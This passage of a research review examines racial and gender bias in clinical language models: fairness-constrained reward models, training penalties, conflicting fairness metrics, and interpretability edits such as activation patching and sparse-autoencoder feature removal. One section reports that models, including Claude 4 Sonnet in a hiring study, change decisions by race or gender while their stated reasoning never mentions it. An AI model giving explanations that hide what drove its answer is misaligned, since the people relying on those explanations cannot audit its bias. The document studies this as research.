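FARO has three versions. One requires the averages to be equal overall (demographic parity). Another applies the limit separately to the pairs the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly (equalized odds). The third requires equality only among people who share an "unrestricted" characteristic, one that may legitimately affect the answer. Choi and colleagues give the example of an educational chatbot whose advice may depend on the user's age but not on gender. They call this version counterfactual fairness, although it compares group averages. Poulain and colleagues use the same term for giving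 one case the same answer after a swap.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records the annotators' backgrounds. They then used the reward models to choose answers to the BBQ questions about stereotypes, which are not clinical. For three small models, the demographic parity version lowered bias by 20 to 54% on questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. The best result was for Gemma 2, whose bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 while its accuracy stayed at about 63%.

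These results compare FARO with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without the limit, so ordinary preference training might have achieved some of the improvement. Choi and colleagues also prove that a language model trained with a FARO reward model will be at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error. The guarantee covers group averages, so two similar patients could still be treated unequally.

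### A penalty that broke a clinical model

Developers can also add a fairness penalty to the training of a model that reads notes:

total loss = prediction error + λ × difference in error rates between groups

A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The usual target is equalized odds, which *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* defines as the same sensitivity and specificity in every group.

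Abulibdeh, Lin and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind in *Integration of fairness-awareness into clinical language processing models*, published in *Communications Medicine* in February 2026. According to *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, a summary from UHN, the Toronto hospital network where Abulibdeh works, the models had to predict a patient's race from clinical notes. Such predictions could help because records often lack the patient's race, and a hospital that doesn't know it cannot check whether it treats racial groups equally.

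The researchers' own post, *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, reports that the penalty made some models substantially fairer, particularly those that started with severe gaps. For others, it lowered accuracy or made training unstable. Even where the main gaps narrowed, differences remained between smaller groups defined by race, sex and age together.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the study, names BERT as a model that became fairer. It reports that scores for BioClinicalBERT, which had already been trained on hospital notes, fell to zero for every group except white patients, but also that the model's average F1 with the penalty was 76.8%. These two results can't describe the same predictions, because an average over several racial groups could not be that high if all but one scored zero. The fall to zero is plausible, since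 the researchers' post also mentions models that drifted toward predicting the majority group.

The penalty is also poorly suited to this task. Equalized odds normally compares sick patients across groups and healthy patients across groups. Here, the model predicts the patient's race, which also defines the groups, so no two groups share a correct answer. The study shows that a fairness penalty can ruin a model that reads notes, but it is weak evidence about how such a penalty would affect diagnosis or treatment.

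The best model did not need the penalty. Unlike the others, it processed each note separately and then combined the results, instead of treating the whole record as one long text. OwnYourAI reports an average F1 of 98.4% for this model without the penalty and between 87.8% and 97.0% with it. The BERT models could process only 512 tokens at a time, so they may have missed the passages that mentioned race. UHN adds that many of the gaps between groups were linked to how clinicians wrote the notes, which a penalty during training cannot change.

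### Why fairness goals conflict

Even with perfect data and stable training, some goals cannot all be met. Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 5% of group B, and a model has the same error rates in both. It finds 80% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick | 200 | 50 |
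| Sick and flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 67% | 30% |
| Unflagged patients who are sick | 5.3% | 1.2% |

Although the model satisfies equalized odds, two out of three patients it flags in group A are sick, while most of those it flags in group B are healthy. A doctor who treated every flagged patient would treat many healthy people in group B, but one who learned to distrust the flags would miss sick people in group A.

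The developers could make the flags equally reliable. If the model still found 40 of the sick patients in group B, it could wrongly flag only 20 of the healthy ones. Its false positive rate would then be 2.1% in group B and 10% in group A, so healthy people in group A would get almost five times as many false alarms. The general relation follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds that a flagged patient is sick = (disease rate / (1 − disease rate)) × (recall / false positive rate)

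If the error rates are the same in both groups, the last fraction is too, so the odds can be equal only if the disease is equally common in both groups. The exception is a model that never raises a false alarm, which no real model achieves. This is one reason Choi and colleagues aim for small differences rather than zero.

Developers therefore have to choose. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a review, recommends different priorities for different tasks. A model that estimates risk should above all be well calibrated, meaning that in every group, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk get the disease. For screening and diagnosis, equal recall matters more, because the main danger is missing sick people. This seems sensible, but it is a judgment about which mistakes are worse, and clinicians and patients should help make it.

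If equal recall is the goal, retraining may be unnecessary. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* found that models missed more stigmatizing language in notes about gender-expansive patients, and that adjusting the cut-off for flagging a note after training reduced the gap. This adjustment takes little effort and is easy to reverse. But if the cut-off depends on the group, two patients with the same score can get different results, which is bias under a swap test. That would matter a great deal if the model were deciding who gets an operation, but it hardly matters when the model is only searching notes for stigmatizing language.

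### When the patient's group should count

The main objection to training a model to give identical answers is that groups can differ for good medical reasons. *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* argues that such differences are not necessarily bias, and that the goal should be equity rather than equality.

Training a model to ignore a patient's group could hide real differences in risk. Suppose two patients have the same symptoms, but the true chance of disease is 20% for the one in group A and 5% for the one in group B. A model that ignored the group would give both patients the average, 12.5%. If doctors order a test whenever the risk is above 15%, the patient in group A would not get a test they should have, even though the model would pass a swap test perfectly.

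Poulain and colleagues recognized this problem and stress checking the questions first, so that, for example, no question about pregnancy complications describes a male patient. This keeps nonsensical cases out of the training data, but a model trained on 1,500 questions in which the patient's group never matters might still learn to ignore it everywhere. The researchers' tests could not detect this, because they chose vignettes in which race and gender should make no difference. A fuller test would add cases in which the right answer depends on the group and check whether the model still changes its answer.

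It is harder to decide when a demographic difference is medically relevant. Sex is often straightforward, since only some patients can be pregnant or have prostate cancer. Race is more difficult. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* notes that models that use race to predict disease face growing scrutiny because they may create or worsen inequalities. One example is the old equation for estimating kidney function, which included race. Recorded disease rates can also mislead, since they partly reflect how doctors diagnose.

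Race also often stands in for something doctors could measure directly, such as a gene, income or exposure to pollution. Once a blood test has shown whether a patient has sickle cell disease, the patient's race adds nothing to the diagnosis. A reasonable rule is that a patient's group should change a recommendation only if good evidence links the group to risk or response to treatment and the rest of the record doesn't already provide that information.

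Developers could build this rule into the training pairs. For most questions, the reference answer would still come from the neutral version. For questions where the group matters, clinicians would write or approve a separate reference answer for each group, so the model would learn when to consider the group and when to ignore it.

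## Can the bias be found and removed inside the model?

Researchers can find where small open models represent a patient's gender and race, and changing those representations changes what the models write. Removing bias this way has worked less well. In the most direct test, deleting the features for race made invented patients less stereotyped but barely affected answers about real notes, where a one-sentence instruction usually did better. Other editing methods look more promising, but their best results come from hiring decisions, and nobody has yet shown that they make medical decisions reliably fair.

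### Copying activations from one text to another

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer uses the surrounding text to update a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. By the middle layers, the activations at the word "sclerosis" may carry information about what the disease is and who usually has it.

Activation patching can locate such information. A researcher runs the model on one text, copies one token's activations at one layer, and pastes them in while the model processes a second text. If the output changes as expected, the copied activations carried the information. This requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't do it with ChatGPT or Claude.

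Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, patched OLMo-7B, a small general model. Like GPT-4, OLMo exaggerates who has which disease, and it made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients women. The researchers copied the activations of "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and pasted them into requests for patients with diseases like these. For each token and layer, they calculated

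rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability that the model gives "Male" as the patient's gender. If patching raises it from 6% to 53%, the score is 0.5, because the patch has covered half the distance to certainty.

The effect was strongest at the last token of the disease's name, in layer 18. The copied activations had no effect at their original strength, but when the researchers at least doubled them, every patient became male. Activations from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% at their original strength. Activations from "prostate" also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences that had nothing to do with medicine, such as one about a nurse losing her job. The text stayed about as fluent as before.

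This is strong evidence that OLMo represents gender in one place, but making every patient male isn't a remedy, because it replaces one distortion with another.

### Race is harder to locate

Of the patients OLMo generated, 74% of those with hepatitis B were Asian and 69% of those with sarcoidosis were Black. Ahsan and colleagues tried to change these patients to other races by patching either a single layer, at up to five times the original strength, or several neighboring layers at once. The table shows the highest share of patients they changed to each race.

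| Disease | New race | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Hispanic | 99% | 98% |
| Hepatitis B | Black | 88% | 73% |
| Hepatitis B | White | 54% | 61% |
| Sarcoidosis | Hispanic | 96% | 98% |
| Sarcoidosis | Asian | 92% | 84% |
| Sarcoidosis | White | 61% | 70% |

They conclude that OLMo's representation of race is more spread out than its representation of gender. That seems right overall, since both early and middle layers had an effect, but the table suggests that the spread varies by race. Intervening on one layer was enough to make the model describe nearly every patient as Hispanic, while no intervention made it describe more than 70% as white. Perhaps the model has a less distinct representation of white patients because writers often don't state that a patient is white.

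They also used patching to run a swap test inside the model rather than in the text. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, all about women with anxiety, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. After removing gendered words and patching in a gender, they got "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. When they patched in a race, they got "yes" 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white patients.

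Stating the group in the prompt gave differences of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. For gender, patching revealed nothing that an ordinary swap test would have missed. The larger racial gap under patching could reflect a hidden bias, but the researchers had doubled the copied activations, which may exaggerate the effect of race compared with mentioning it in the prompt. The gap also varied by ±5.8 points across the four wordings of the question, so the two methods' results may not really differ.

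The effects on diagnosis were small. When OLMo ranked possible diagnoses by likelihood, the average position of the correct one differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each came from a single case.

### A feature for Black patients that also responds to cocaine

Patching can show where a model represents race, but not what else the same numbers represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts, or features. It approximates a token's activations, h, as

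h ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + b

Each w is a fixed pattern of numbers for one feature, and each z is how active that feature is at this token. The network learns to keep most z values at zero, so only a few features describe any one token. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the passages where it is most active. They can then strengthen the feature by raising its z, or remove it by setting z to zero.

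In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace applied existing SAEs with about 16,000 features to two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They ran discharge summaries of Black and white adults from MIMIC-III through the models and looked for the features that best predicted race. The best one in each model responded to "African-American". Alone, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. (Other models have guessed race more accurately from redacted notes.)

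The smaller model's feature activated on some medically reasonable topics, such as preterm labor and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black women. But it also activated on cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. The larger model's feature had similar associations, as did one in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Gemma is a general model, so it may have learned these links from text other than hospital notes.

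Ahsan and Wallace also found that public labels for features can be misleading in medicine. One feature was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it responded to heart valve replacements. Anyone who searches a clinical model for bias should therefore check the labels against clinical text first.

### Strengthening the feature

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature affects the models' answers by strengthening it while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. They asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. When they strengthened a feature for white patients instead, the share fell by 1 point in the smaller model and rose by 9 in the larger.

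The feature clearly affects the answers, but these figures probably overstate the effect of race in normal use. The researchers chose how much to strengthen the feature by trying settings on 100 other summaries and favoring those that produced more "yes" answers in fluent text. The feature also responds to violence and prison, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly, rather than only indicating that the patient was Black. The comparison with white patients isn't quite fair because it used features from later layers. Those in the middle layers responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

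A simple check would be to run an ordinary swap test with the same summaries and question. If the answers hardly changed, the model would have a troubling association that rarely affects its output.

### The written reasoning does not mention race

Ahsan and Wallace also had the models explain their answers and searched the explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", but found none. In one example, the model recorded the patient's race as African American, as the prompt required, then answered "yes" and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

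Models can also leave race and gender out of their explanations when researchers haven't altered their activations, so the intervention alone doesn't explain the omission. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had chatbots screen job applicants and changed only the race or gender that each resume suggested. The change reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision for 63 resumes, and none of its reasoning mentioned race or gender. The triage explanations in *Disparity Laundering* also left out race.

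A model produces an explanation by predicting more text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes how it reached the answer, even when no deception is involved. Reading explanations is therefore a poor way to check for racial bias.

### Removing the feature

If a feature links Black patients with cocaine, removing it might break the link. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on invented patients. They chose diseases to which the feature responds strongly and had the models write 500 vignettes for each disease. They compared removing the feature with prompting the models to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. The table shows the share of patients in the vignettes who were Black.

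| Condition (model) | Unchanged | Feature removed | Fairness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

In every case, removal lowered the share more than the prompt did. The study treats a lower share as better, which is reasonable when a model starts at 99%, but it gives no real figures to aim for. Fibroids are more common in Black women, so a method that kept lowering the share would eventually make it too low.

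The next tests were closer to clinical work. The researchers gave the models summaries of real hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They also asked whether to offer pain medication in the written Q-Pain cases. Each case had one version with a Black patient and one with a white patient. For each version, the researchers subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", which gives the log odds of "yes". The table converts the difference between the two versions into an odds ratio.

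| Question | Model | Odds of "yes", Black version relative to white | Change in preference after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 1.16 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 1.20 | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 1.67 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 1.19 | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9B | 0.82 | 0.3% |

This time they removed every feature they could identify as related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The model's overall preference, shown in the last column, hardly changed. The racial gap hardly changed either. It narrowed by about a tenth for fibroids and a sixth for high blood pressure, and stayed the same for the other three tests. Removing the features from five layers instead of one did not help.

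A prompt telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly narrowed the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the prompt overcorrected, shifting the model strongly toward "yes" for white patients. The prompt was still the better method overall, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

### Is race entangled with medicine?

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the task explains the difference. Inventing a patient is simple, and one feature may largely decide the patient's race. When a model reads a long note, information about race may spread across many features and become entangled with clinical concepts. Suppose the word "African-American" makes a feature for heavy bleeding slightly more active, which raises the predicted risk of fibroids. Removing the race features afterward would leave the extra risk in place, but the model would lose real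 evidence of fibroids if the bleeding feature were removed instead.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the SAEs may have missed much of the models' information about race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found signs of this in a larger model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which they tested on invented mortgage applications. Changing its activations along the average difference between applicants with Black and white names turned nearly all of 32 approvals into denials. Yet they found no feature for race in the SAEs they tried. They suggest that the model spreads race over many features, or that 16,000 features are too few to capture it.

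Three experiments could help to separate these explanations:

1. Remove the race features, then train a new classifier to predict the stated race from what is left. If it succeeds, the removal was incomplete. (In *Hurtful Words*, a new classifier could still detect gender after debiasing.)
2. Copy activations from the white version of a note into the Black version, one token and layer at a time. If copying only the word for race closes the gap even in the middle layers, race is not entangled there and the SAEs are at fault. If the gap closes only when the copy includes words for symptoms, that supports entanglement.
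3. Remove whichever features carry the racial gap, whatever their labels, and check the answers against confirmed diagnoses. A fairer but less accurate model would be the clearest sign that race and medicine share features.

The closest follow-up on clinical text supports the idea that information about race is spread across the model. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) studied three general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using sentences from MIMIC-III. Some sentences stated the patient's race, while others only hinted at it through a language or country. The two kinds of clue involved partly different neurons (single units in the network). When the models guessed race from the hints alone, Llama 3.1 labeled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian.

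In the cases where a model had made its most common error, reversing the neurons for explicit race words eliminated that error. Llama then gave the right answer about 80% of the time. Reversing the neurons for indirect hints left some of the error in place. The models had only three races to choose from, so suppressing "Asian" left two, which makes the result for explicit race words less impressive. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the change made any diagnosis or treatment fairer.

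### Editing a direction instead of a feature

The hiring study shows that editing can work on a realistic task. Karvonen and Marks did not use SAEs. They took the average activations for two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and calculated the direction from one average to the other. They then moved every token's activations to the midpoint along that direction, in every layer:

new v = v − (v · u − b) u

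Here v is the token's activations, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v · u is the token's position along u, and b is the midpoint. After the change, every token has the same position along u, so that position no longer separates the groups.

Before the edit, four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters favored Black applicants by up to 11 percentage points, even when instructed to be fair. The edit brought the gap below 2.5 points in every case. It also worked when the name of a college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

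Ahsan and Wallace may therefore have failed because they removed only a few features from one to five layers, a much weaker intervention than the hiring edit. But hiring is also an easier problem, because an applicant's race should never affect the decision. A patient's ancestry is sometimes medically relevant, and the hiring edit does not distinguish relevant uses from irrelevant ones. Nobody seems to have tried it on clinical notes.

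An edit that works on one kind of text may fail on another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) averaged out a small Gemma model's representation of race, which reduced its racial bias in university admissions by 37 to 57%. The same edit could fail when they changed the prompt's format. Hospital notes vary far more than those prompts did, so a hospital would have to retest any such edit in each department.

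### Correcting one answer at a time

The newest clinical method does not look for race or gender. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to classify whether patients had each of 16 diseases, based on their discharge summaries. They chose diseases for which gender should not affect the answer, given the evidence in the note. Changing the stated gender still changed 25.1% of the answers, and 53.5% of those about hypertension.

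Their method uses the activations at each layer to estimate whether the model favors "yes" or "no". If an early layer and the last layer agree and the preference has grown, the method pushes the answer further in that direction. If both favor "yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes the answer toward "no". Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. It corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 35.7% of the wrong answers but made 47.5% of the right ones wrong.

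The gain in fairness was modest. After the correction, changing the gender still altered 21.5% of the answers on average (38.0% for hypertension), and the figure rose for two of the diseases. Rewording the prompt alone lowered the average about as much, to 21.2%, and combining the two lowered it to 16.1%. Some of the remaining changes may not be bias, because the researchers changed the gender in the prompt but not in the note, and a model may react to the contradiction.

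The method did better on drug use in MIMIC-III notes, where Sakib and colleagues had earlier found that mentions of alcohol and smoking mislead models. Deleting those mentions changed 31.7% of the answers before the correction and 16.8% after it. The researchers did not test race, and the method works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, so it can't correct a treatment plan.

### Editing as an audit

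Changing activations can also reveal bias that a swap test misses. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compared the two approaches on several tasks. When Llama 3.1 judged loan applicants, changing the stated gender moved its predictions by less than 1 percentage point, but shifting its internal representation of gender moved them by about 5. On medical exam questions, both methods found differences of less than 1 point for most models, including one with extra biomedical training. This is reassuring for exam questions, but it may not hold for hospital notes, which often lack the neutral wording and single right answer of an exam question.
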